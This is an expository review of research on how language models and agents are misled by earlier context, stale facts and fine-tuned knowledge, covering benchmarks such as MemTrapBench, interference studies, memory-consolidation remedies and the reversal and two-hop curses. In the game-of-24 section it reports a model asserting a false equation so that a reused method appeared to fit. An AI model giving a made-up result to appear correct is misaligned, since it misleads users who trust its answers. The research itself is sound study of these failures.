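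In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied the moment when an agent first acts on a bad memory. They gave web-browsing agents plausible advice that was wrong for the current task. All five models followed it on their first step between 63 and 72 percent of the time, but the consequences varied much more. Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice hardly more often than the weakest model, but on the tasks where it did, its success rate fell from 49.0 to 23.5 percent, while the weakest model's fell from 23.4 to 21.3 percent.

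### MemTrapBench

The largest of these tests, *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is built around misleading memories. (Chen and colleagues' benchmark for browsing agents has the same name but is unrelated.) Wang and Luo's 1,050 cases start from hand-written outlines that specify a subject, a trap, the correct answer, and the habit or belief that the conversation should establish. GPT-5.4 expanded each outline into a conversation of 18 to 40 turns that establishes the habit or belief, usually moves on to unrelated matters, and ends with a question to which it does not apply. Automatic filters and human experts then removed or revised bad cases. Each final question makes sense on its own, so the researchers could ask it with and without the memory.

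The cases fall into four categories:

- **Task Boundary** (350 cases) tests whether rules from one task carry over to the next. After a long discussion of a strict XML format for a production system, the user asks for a battery voltage as a plain number, and the model wraps it in XML.
- **Cognitive Bias** (350 cases) tests whether a method that has worked before crowds out a different one that the new problem needs.
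- **Trauma** (150 cases) tests whether harsh criticism makes a model avoid a correct answer. A user berates the model for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition, and the model then withholds it from another child who needs it. The name is only an analogy.
- **Safety** (200 cases) tests whether a false premise from earlier in the conversation, such as a rule from a game, affects advice about the real world.

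The first two are the closest to reused answers. Trauma is nearly the reverse, since the model avoids an answer it should repeat.

GPT-5.2 graded each response for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The scores below are averages over those qualities, so they are not percentages of correct answers.

| Category | Gemini-3-Flash, no memory | Gemini-3-Flash, full history | Qwen3-30B, no memory | Qwen3-30B, full history |
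|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Boundary | 87.1 | 47.0 | 85.8 | 77.0 |
| Cognitive Bias | 71.0 | 44.4 | 63.2 | 50.9 |
| Trauma | 86.7 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 90.3 |
| Safety | 95.9 | 81.9 | 91.2 | 65.8 |
| Average | 85.2 | 60.7 | 81.8 | 71.0 |

Wang and colleagues also tried four memory systems that compress or select from the history. The best of them averaged 71.2 with Gemini and 70.1 with Qwen, each more than 10 points below the same model with no memory. With the full history, Gemini lost 40 points on Task Boundary and Qwen lost 9, while Qwen lost more on Safety and gained slightly on Trauma.

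To test whether any long conversation could cause the low scores, the researchers took a subset of the Task Boundary cases and wrote a history that kept the same task and relevant information but left out the trap. The average score was 94.39 with this history, 92.29 with no memory and 31.05 with the trap, so the trap caused the drop on these cases, not the extra text. Keeping only a quarter of the trap history still lowered the score to 36.03.

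The subset was harder than the benchmark as a whole, and much of the drop was in format. With the trap, correctness fell from 97.7 to 45.3 and format from 89.4 to 21.9. A similar check on the Trauma cases found a smaller difference, with averages of 84.3 without the abuse and 69.4 with it.

### A game of 24

One of the benchmark's examples uses a number game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The history contains solved games such as 6, 8, 6, 8:

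(6 × 8) / (8 − 6) = 48 / 2 = 24.

All of them use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Then comes 4, 1, 1, 1. With those four operations the highest possible result is 12, from 4 × (1 + 1 + 1). The solution is to use a factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to a given one:

4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24.

Without the history, Gemini found this. With it, the model kept trying the four basic operations and missed the factorial.

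The game's usual rules allow only the basic operations. Wang and colleagues allow others, and they point out that the model used a factorial when it had no memory. But a history of games solved without factorials is some evidence that the user has the usual rules in mind, and a careful person might conclude the same. Under those rules, the model should have answered that there was no solution.

A second game is harder to excuse. Given 0, 2, 2, 8 and no memory, the model used the fact that 0! equals 1:

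8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 8 × 3 = 24.

With the earlier games in its memory, the model answered that (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0 = 24, but the left side equals 32. The model had reused the earlier kind of solution and given a false result to make it fit.

In some milder Cognitive Bias cases, the old method still works but takes much longer than necessary, as in the water-jar experiments on people. The benchmark deducts marks for inefficiency, so some of the answers behind a low score may be correct.

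A model may notice that the situation has changed and still fall into a trap. The researchers deliberately kept cases in which the model or memory system recognised the difference and still failed. This counts against the simplest explanation of the last step in Ana's case, that the model doesn't notice her age.

### When earlier examples help

All of these benchmarks select tasks where memory is likely to cause errors, so they can't show how often memory misleads a model in ordinary use. Some of the same studies suggest that it often helps. Li and colleagues' household agent completed 79.9 percent of its tasks with freshly collected records in the current wording, compared with 72.4 percent without records. Chen and colleagues tested automatically written memories on 684 web tasks that they had not selected for sensitivity to memory. One model's success rate fell by 1.9 points and another's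 rose by 1.7.

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the water-jar effect in language models, using equations in which a shortcut sometimes applies. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the 7s cancel, so the missing number is 5 + 9, or 14. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, nothing cancels, so the solver must add up the left side and subtract 3 to get 18. Each model attempted six problems of one type, with or without first seeing six solved problems of the other type.

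Seeing solved problems first mostly improved the models' accuracy, which suggests they weren't stuck on old methods. GPT-4o went from 33 to 66 percent on the shortcut problems after seeing solved problems of the longer kind. Across three models and two ways of prompting, accuracy fell only once, when Llama-3.1-8B went from one correct answer out of six to none.

With six problems per condition, one answer changes the score by about 17 percentage points, so the results are very rough. The test was also weak, because the longer method also gives the right answer to the shortcut problems. Haq and colleagues still see signs of a mental set, since models took more steps when asked to reason step by step. But models took the same number of steps with and without the earlier problems, so the instruction to reason is a more likely cause. The study is too small to show that earlier problems are harmless,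 but it suggests that similar problems with a different best method are not enough to cause a failure, at least when the old method still works.

### Warning the model about a bad match

The best-tested remedies for such traps leave the old material in memory and warn the model about it. One comes from *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which addresses tasks that look alike but have opposite goals. For example, instructions for heating tin until it melts share most of their content with instructions for cooling tin until it solidifies. An ordinary memory search may return the wrong instructions, and an agent that follows them will move further from its goal with every step.

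Zhu and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent with built-in memory, on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. On one type of task, finding a living thing, Hermes scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved it. The researchers explain that Hermes had retrieved a procedure for the opposite goal and followed it word for word.

Their own system, STRATA, scores the match between a task and a stored entry with a weighted sum:

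s = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × goal + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × shared words.

The tags record the operation and the object, and their score is the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags across both sets. "Heat, tin" and "cool, tin" share one tag out of three, so the tag term contributes 0.10 instead of the 0.30 for a perfect match. If everything else matched perfectly, the total would still be 0.80, far above STRATA's threshold of 0.35 for using an entry.

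STRATA therefore adds "contrast edges", which link entries with opposite operations. When a search returns one entry, it also returns its opposite, with a prominent warning not to confuse the two. With the rest of the system unchanged, the links raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7 and success in ALFWorld from 89.5 to 98.6 percent. The gain was only 1.8 points on WebArena, whose web tasks involve few opposites. This pattern is consistent with the warnings helping models avoid confusing opposite operations.

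The 18-point gain on ScienceWorld is less certain than it looks, because there were only 23 tasks and the gain amounts to about four of them. All the results come from one family of models, DeepSeek-V4. A more basic limit is that the system does not discover opposites itself. The researchers supplied two pairs, heat and cool, and create and delete. The opposite of finding a living thing is presumably finding a non-living one, but that pair is not on the list, so it is unclear whether the rule would have prevented the Hermes failure. The rule would not help with Ana's question, which has the same goal as Ben's and differs only in a number.

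Wang and colleagues propose a more general remedy, AdaptiveMem, which is a standing instruction that requires no change to the memory system. It describes the four kinds of trap in MemTrapBench. Before answering, the model should work out the current task from the latest question alone and keep only the earlier material that clearly applies. If memory and the question conflict, it should give priority to established facts, safety and the question.

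On 200 randomly chosen cases, the instruction raised Gemini's score by 11.3 to 14.9 points, depending on the memory system, but Qwen's by only 2.5 to 4.2. Neither model did worse on LongMemEval, a standard test of whether a system can use information from long conversations, so the instruction did not simply make them ignore their memory.

Gemini's gain of 11.8 points is substantial but doesn't recover all the points lost to the traps. It would raise Gemini's average with the full history from 60.7 to about 72.5, compared with 85.2 with no memory. The instruction also names the traps that the benchmark contains, so it may work less well on traps it does not describe.

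## How does outdated material interfere with later answers?

MemTrapBench's traps work because an earlier answer or habit seems to fit a new question. Outdated material can also cause errors when the new question doesn't resemble an earlier one. Suppose the town raises the standard price of a permit from 40 to 50 marks, and the model's context contains both prices. If a user asks what a permit costs now and the model answers 40, the problem is stale context, which is information that was once correct but no longer applies. To answer correctly, the model has to suppress the old price, even though it was right to use it before.

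A single wrong answer can involve both outdated context and reliance on a shortcut. If Ana, still 19, applies after the increase, she should pay half of 50 marks.

| Answer for Ana | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 25 | Correct |
| 20 | Right rule, old price: stale context |
| 50 | Current price, no discount: possibly Ben's method reused |
| 40 | Old price and no discount, or Ben's answer copied whole |

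An answer of 40 is as ambiguous as it was before the increase, but now it is out of date under either explanation.

### Recalling the last of many values

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older material disrupts the recall of newer material, and retroactive interference when the reverse happens.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for the first kind of interference by giving them a stream of updates to a set of keys and asking for the last value of every key. If the key "visual art" had the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and seascape, in that order, the correct answer would be "seascape". The full test had 46 keys with between 3 and 400 updates each, all shuffled together.

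Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, which means that

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of updates per key),

where a and b depend on the model. Going from 10 to 20 updates therefore costs about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from further back, and eventually many were values that had never appeared.

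More updates also make the text longer, so the decline could be due to length alone. Wang and Sun tested this by varying how many keys they asked about while keeping the stream the same. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right with two keys but less than 5 percent right with 46. Length therefore isn't the whole explanation, but the model also had to give many more answers with 46 keys.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about a single item, such as the identifier assigned to a storage bin, after 256 old values. As a cleaner control, they replaced the old values with the same number of words of neutral text. GPT-4o answered at most 4 of 36 questions correctly with the old values and all 36 without them.

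Telling models to ignore the old values did little. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a key, accuracy at 100 updates improved by less than 10 percentage points. The errors then clustered on values just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn the models' attention to them.

A fake exchange worked much better. In it, a user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user starts a new task with the remaining updates. With this exchange inserted, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45. But the reset came 120 updates before the end, which left fewer than three updates per key on average. The test would have been easy for a model that had discarded everything earlier, so the reset only partly worked. It also doesn't help when some of the earlier material still matters.

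### Thirty-nine models and the reverse test

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested both kinds of interference with identical streams. They asked for the last value of each key to measure proactive interference and the first value to measure retroactive interference. They obtained complete results for 39 models.

With three values per key, the models averaged about 94 percent accuracy on both the first and last values. With 300 values per key, they averaged 24.6 percent on the first and 3 percent on the last.

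To summarise each model's results, Chattaraj and Raj calculated an endurance score, the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale:

score = ∫ A(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300,

where A(N) is the percentage of correct answers with N values per key. A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last values, by an average of 69.5 points. The gap varied between models with a standard deviation of about 40 points, which gives the paper's effect size, Cohen's d:

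d = average gap / standard deviation of the gaps ≈ 1.73.

Psychologists usually call an effect size above 0.8 large. The 1.73 here means that the average gap was large compared with how much the gap varied from model to model, not that proactive interference was 1.73 times as strong.

Models still varied considerably. Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced, with 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on last values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. The o1 result looks suspicious because it would be strange for a model to recall the first of 300 values perfectly and fail completely on the last of 10. If the tested levels are joined by straight lines, 22.0 is exactly the score of a model that gets everything right with 3 values per key and nothing right with 10 or more. The related o4-mini has the same score. Across all the models tested, 42.5 percent of the errors on last values were answers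 that gave no value, so some low scores may reflect incomplete or unreadable answers. This weakens the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are especially bad at tracking changes.

Chattaraj and Raj, who tested no people themselves, cite earlier research showing that in comparable experiments on people, new material usually disrupts old material more than old material disrupts new. They note that the balance depends on the experiment and that long practice with the earlier material can reverse it. Wang and Sun cite another difference between people and models. As old values accumulate, people's recall of the latest value tends to level off, while the models' accuracy kept falling.

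Neither comparison is quite exact, because a person in these experiments has to remember the list, while a model still has all of it in its context. The model's failure is therefore more like picking the wrong item from a written list than forgetting what was on it.

### Why being last is not enough

It is natural to assume that a model will favour whatever it read most recently. Guo and colleagues offer a simple account of why it may not. Attention divides a fixed total of influence among the earlier parts of the text. In a simplified model with one layer, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If the current value gets r times as much attention as each of k old values, then among those values

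P(current) = r / (r + k).

If r = 10, a strong preference for the current value, the chance of choosing it is 91 percent against one old value, 50 percent against ten, and 9 percent against a hundred. The chance falls because there are more old values, while r stays the same. Plotted against the logarithm of k, this formula gives an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle, which is compatible with the decline that Wang and Sun found.

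The formula does not determine whether r is greater than 1. Guo and colleagues show that a common method of encoding word positions does not guarantee that nearer text gets more attention. A full model has to learn to favour the latest update, and some evidently do.

The researchers also looked for the current value inside two small models, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. When the models wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. These averages fell to between 3 and 6 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels as a check. The models had processed the update even when they answered with an old value.

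Shifting attention towards the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7 to 88.6 percent without changing its weights. This is good evidence that selection was the problem, but the method is so far of limited use as a remedy because the software must first identify the current value. Once it has, it could add a reminder to the prompt instead. Reminders worked better than shifting attention in the Qwen and Mistral models and worse in the Llama and Gemma models.

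Repeating an old value can also make a model more likely to answer with it, even when the text labels it as old. In one dialogue, a user changed their preferred learning style from visual to reading and later mentioned that visual was no longer current, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered "visual". Across 600 such dialogues, moving the reminder closer to the question raised how often the model gave the old answer from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. For a small model, a correction like "the permit no longer costs 40 marks" may therefore do some harm if it comes just before the question. GPT-4o never gave an old answer in this test.

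### Do newer models still fail?

Some newer models have largely overcome the problem on simple updates. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly after 256 old values, where GPT-4o had failed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. But each question asked for only one value. In the test by Chattaraj and Raj, which had 46 keys, GPT-5 scored just 99.2 out of 188 on last values, so the number of keys to track probably still matters.

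Guo and colleagues also tested models on decisions that depended on several changing requirements, such as booking a venue, caterer and shuttle after the budget and guest list changed. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each made the best choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining cases were technical failures or answers in an unusable format, and no readable answer relied on an outdated requirement.

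The models did make errors on a much harder test. They read a log of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software packages between 16 slots, then had to say what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and on nine others it ran out of space before giving an answer. Both got all 40 right when given a list of the final contents.

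Guo and colleagues present this as a more complex form of the same problem, but it may be a different one. All of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. But with only 16 items and so many moves, nearly every item has probably been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value. In one failure that Guo and colleagues trace in detail, Opus worked backwards correctly through 210 moves and then misread one. That looks more like a slip in a long calculation than interference from an outdated fact.

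### Agents that carry old rules forward

An agent's outdated material may be a rule it worked out for itself. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) followed such rules through the Python scripts and text notes that an agent wrote while playing games that come without instructions. Each new level could change the game's rules, and the agent wasn't told what had changed.

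In the game m0r0, the player brings two markers together, and the horizontal control is mirrored. The direction that worked on level 4 was reversed on level 5 and reversed again on level 6. In all three Claude Opus 5 runs, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5, which was a reasonable first guess because it had no evidence of a change until it moved.

Two of the runs then made the direction a parameter, a value that the script must receive each time it executes. On level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third run corrected the stored value on level 5 but still assumed it would stay the same, so it carried the correction into level 6, where it was wrong, and had to change it back.

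Wu and colleagues call this kind of error the most damaging in their traces, but its effect was modest, since the third run still cleared all 183 levels across the full set of games. The error matters more where a wrong first move is hard or impossible to undo.

The agent's notes were less adaptable than its scripts. It added corrections without deleting the claims they replaced. In another game, it first described the player as two cells wide, then "corrected" this to one cell, and 80 actions later went back to two. Both versions stayed in the file, and the agent marked neither as withdrawn. It could settle such contradictions because it also had a complete log of the game.

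In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how rules learned on one kind of task affect performance on other kinds. They used Gemini 3.6 Flash with three methods that update an agent's instructions or memory after each batch of tasks. The methods produced an overall gain on most sequences of tasks, but the average included some clear losses.

GEPA is a method that rewrites a set of strategies in an agent's prompt. After two batches of database questions, the prompt included instructions to explore the database and verify results. The next tasks were requests with missing details, which the agent should have asked the user for. Before the agent had practised any of these tasks, its accuracy on them was already 6.8 percentage points lower than with the original prompt. The instructions were sound advice for database questions, but they encouraged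 the agent to look things up instead of asking the user.

Later practice also interfered with earlier learning. In a separate sequence, the agent first practised requests with missing details and learned to ask about them more often, which raised its accuracy by 15.5 points. It then practised similar but complete requests, where unnecessary questions counted against it, and GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would act immediately. The agent then asked for clarification in only 11.2 percent of attempts at the incomplete requests, down from 29.8 percent, and kept only 2.5 points of its accuracy gain.

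Storing separate memories instead of one shared prompt did not solve this. ReasoningBank, another of the methods, retrieves the most similar past experience. The complete and incomplete requests were so alike that, after both batches, 52 percent of incomplete requests retrieved a memory from the complete ones. The best match had an average similarity of about 0.84 whether it came from the right group or the wrong one, so no similarity threshold could have separated them.

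### Removing what no longer applies

If old versions of a fact compete with new ones, one remedy is to keep the old ones out of the context. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several ways to do this on 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions. This is unsurprising because "Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe" matches a question about his current team just as well as the newer statement does.

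Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5 percent of the time. But the old version usually stayed in the context beside it, and one of Murshed's two answering models did worse with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same first result for every question, so a test that checks only the first result would score them equally. Their other results differed, and when the statements carried no dates, the answering models' accuracy differed between the two systems by 29.5 and 65.6 points.

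When the software overwrote the old statement, the current version ranked first 97.2 percent of the time, and the top five results never mixed old and new versions. However, the software must recognise that two statements concern the same fact. It matched full names, so when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the score fell to 16.9 percent. A more flexible way of matching names raised it to 71.4 percent.

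Some changes are harder to detect because they make other memories outdated without contradicting them. If a user moves to another city, a stored note about their usual gym is probably out of date too. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios involving outdated memories and found that they struggled to recognise such effects. The models also tended to accept outdated assumptions in users' questions. The paper proposes revising related memories as soon as new information arrives, and presents a prototype that does this.

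Commercial assistants already do something similar by consolidating memory, periodically merging entries and rewriting them to reflect what is current. *Supersede* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system, Dreaming, succeeded 75.1 percent of the time in the company's own test of updating outdated context, up from 9.4 percent in 2024. OpenAI has not released the test, so outsiders can't tell how hard the cases were.

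Consolidation could also happen inside the model. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) describes SleepGate, a component that learns to reduce attention to entries that later ones have replaced. A small test model with SleepGate recalled the latest of 5 values 99.5 percent of the time and the latest of 10 values 97 percent of the time, but its accuracy was only 16.5 percent with 30 values.

The other methods all stayed at or below 18 percent, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the ordinary version of the model had barely learned the task. It scored 8 percent even when there was only one value and nothing to interfere with it. SleepGate shows that a network can learn to suppress old entries, but its model had fewer than a million weights, and whether this would help a large language model is unknown.

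Consolidation can also discard material that is still correct. In one sequence that Chen and colleagues tested, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice into one when the tasks changed, cutting 3,386 characters to 1,034. By the end of the sequence, a 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared. Rewriting can also make a guess look like a fact. An earlier version of the ARC-AGI-3 agent reduced 2,416 memory entries to 106, filed an untested inference about a move limit under "confirmed mechanics", and treated the limit as true from then on. The later agent could throw away scripts with much less risk because Wu and colleagues kept the full log outside its memory, where the agent could search it without loading it all into context.

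## Why can a model state a newly trained fact but not reason with it?

The failures so far involved text that the model could read as it answered. A fine-tuned model has to recall the new material from its weights. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on two separate documents, one stating that a permit costs 40 marks and the other that a mark is worth 3 crowns. Experiments with similar pairs of facts suggest that the model will soon answer review questions about either fact almost perfectly. But if it has to give the permit's price in crowns without first writing out the steps, it may do no better than guessing.

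LearnerAgent's good results on integration questions are little guide here, because its lessons stayed in a text memory.

### The reversal curse and the two-hop curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure that involves only one fact. A model trained on "A is B" does not thereby learn to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. For example, a model that has only seen Valentina Tereshkova's name followed by the description "the first woman to travel to space" generally can't say who the first woman in space was, although a person who learned the fact in that order could.

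To make sure the model had not already learned the facts, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact. For celebrities whose descriptions came first in training, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when asked with the name. For celebrities whose names came first, accuracy was 50 percent in the trained order and zero in reverse. The model had not even partly learned the reverse order, since it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders did not help.

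The evidence on real people is less direct. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers could not see GPT-4's training data, so they could only infer that the celebrity's name mostly comes before the parent's in that data.

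The two-hop curse affects integration questions. It means that a model can state each of two facts but can't use the answer to one as a step towards the other. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which a model learns that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model is then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The question doesn't name Hay, the bridge entity, so the model has to work out that she is Russ's spouse and then recall where she was born.

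Balesni and colleagues invented 693 such trios of two people and a city. The training data included the separate facts about every trio, but it included the combined question and its answer for only 450 of them, so that the models could learn how to chain facts. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts, but their direct answers to the combined questions about the other 243 trios were no better than chance.

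The same researchers found exceptions to the curse. Llama 3 8B answered some combined questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was new. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say who created her favourite language, using what it already knew about Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly. That is low given that it got about 65 percent of the second steps right on their own, but it is clearly above chance, so a model can chain facts without writing out the steps.

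### Some integration questions are easier

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found that the result also depends on the kind of integration question. They fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. The models then recalled 97 to 100 percent of the facts, but they correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of chained questions, such as which drug targets the protein expressed in embryos.

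But when a question asked what two things had in common, accuracy was 77 to 98 percent. One such question asked which protein is a carrier for both Acitretin and Propiolactone. The model had learned the answer, ALB, for each drug separately, so it could get this question right by recalling the carrier for one drug and ignoring the other. In the chained question, the protein only links one fact to the next, so giving it as the answer would be wrong.

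### The same facts in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then compared how well it answered the same multiple-choice questions in each case.

A model fine-tuned on documents about the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiments scored near zero on reversed questions, while a model with those documents in its prompt scored nearly 100 percent. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always chose names that had been answers during training.

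The contrast was weaker on a more realistic set of facts. Lampinen and colleagues used facts about 110 real categories of animals and objects, but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The documents might say that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony (standing for "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded"), and the test would be whether gruds are rony. Having the documents in the prompt gave a moderate advantage over training on them for such inferences. Neither method did well when the documents gave only one fact about a category.

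Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals here. The researchers suggest that models can reach the answer through related facts. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may link eagles to birds by association, without reversing anything. The comparison is slightly uneven because, on the largest datasets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, since models did worse with longer prompts.

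The researchers also used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that linked one document to another, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on this expanded data often did better than models with the original documents in the prompt. The drawback is that someone must decide which inferences to generate before knowing which questions will come up.

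Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, found a similar gap with real news. They wrote four-option questions about events of 2024 and tested three 7-billion-parameter models trained on older data. Training on the raw articles raised accuracy only from 28–33 percent to 32–39 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Retrieving relevant passages and adding them to the prompt raised it to 65–75 percent.

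Fine-tuning on practice questions did best, at 81 to 88 percent. However, the practice and test questions came from the same passages, so the practice questions may have covered some of the test answers.

### Latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem. Latent learning means picking up information that is no use for the current task but may be useful later, as the unrewarded rats did in their maze. The researchers argue that models mostly fail to do this when they store information in their weights. For a model that has trained on "Plato taught Aristotle", they predict the following:

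| Question | Is the sentence in the context? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | Correct |
| Who did Plato teach? | No | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Usually wrong |

To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch. In one experiment, the models learned many codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into other symbols. The models saw every codebook in full and practised encoding messages, but the practice messages for some codebooks left out certain symbols. Afterwards, the models could recite the entries for those symbols and could use them to encode a message if the codebook was in the context. Without the codebook in the context, they scored close to zero on messages made of those symbols, although they had learned both the entries and how to encode.

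The researchers then gave the models an "oracle" memory, which always places at least one relevant training document in the context, usually among irrelevant ones. With this memory, the models did very well on the unpractised symbols and on 200 reversed facts that the researchers had kept out of training. Retrieving only irrelevant documents made little difference.

Retrieval helps because the original sentence contains more than the model learned from it. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught", but it doesn't directly train the model to produce "Plato" when asked who taught Aristotle. When the sentence is back in the context, the model can use either name to find the other, which is easier than recalling the answer from its weights.

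For this to work, the model must already know how to use text in its context. The small models learned this partly from training documents that contained both a fact and its reversal. Without those documents, the model with retrieval got only about 12 percent of the held-out reversals right. When the equivalent practice was removed from the codebook data, it got about 6 percent right on the codebook test.

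The oracle also avoids the search errors of a real agent memory. And even with the right records, models were far from perfect at finding their way to new targets in a maze. (Having all the material in the prompt does not guarantee success on complex tasks either, as the next section explains.)

### Why the second step fails

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity causes trouble because the model learns it in two different roles. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to start from the word "Hay" in the text. When the model directly answers where Russ's spouse was born, "Hay" never appears in the text, so the second step must start from the first step's internal result. Training doesn't ensure that this result is in a form the second step can use.

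Layer order alone doesn't explain the failure. A transformer processes each token through its layers in a fixed order, so it can't look up the second fact if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. But about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and the models still failed when the researchers trained the first facts into early layers and the second facts into later ones.

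In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts. The model could answer a new question combining two facts if it had been trained on the second fact as the second step of another combination, but it failed if it had seen that fact only on its own. When the model recalled a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only turned it into output. Training on a fact alone therefore never taught the upper layers to look it up, as the second step requires.

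Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, improved small models' answers to two-step questions by adding trivial training examples in which the bridge entity is both the question and the answer. The models were almost perfect on the simplest version of the task, but their accuracy declined with more relations. They also seemed to learn a direct link from the first entity to the final answer instead of reasoning in two steps.

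### Writing a fact in a form the model can use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the same mismatch in ordinary pretrained models. Most of the tests use invented changes to real facts. In one, Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to believe that the Russian skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, then asked for the official language of her country of citizenship. The model answered "Latvia", which is the bridge between the two facts, instead of naming a language. In another, the model learned that gelato comes from Portugal, but when asked for the capital of gelato's country of origin, it answered "Rome".

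After fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights recalled the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time. Before fine-tuning, they already knew 86 to 91 percent of the facts needed for the second step. Yet the fine-tuned models answered only 30 percent of 213 two-step questions correctly. When the new fact itself was the final answer, they were right 81 to 89 percent of the time. The original models answered only 51 to 54 percent of the same questions correctly when asked about their existing knowledge. Fine-tuning therefore explains the drop from about half to 30 percent, but not the rest of the errors.

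To find where the second step picks up the bridge, Shi used patching, which means overwriting part of a network's internal activity as it runs. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Shi took questions containing a description like "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" and replaced the hidden state at the end of the description, one layer at a time. The replacement was the hidden state the original model produced when it processed the correct country's name in a plain sentence, "This is about Latvia".

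On a separate set of questions, patching an early or middle layer raised accuracy from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent. That is a large part of the possible gain, since naming the country in the question raised accuracy to only 22–34 percent. Patching a late layer did not work. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the best results came from layers 2 to 10.

Shi also tested when the model no longer needs the bridge by blocking later tokens from attending to the description from a given layer onwards. Qwen2.5 kept 99 percent of its correct answers when the block began at layer 24 and 86 percent when it began at layer 22.

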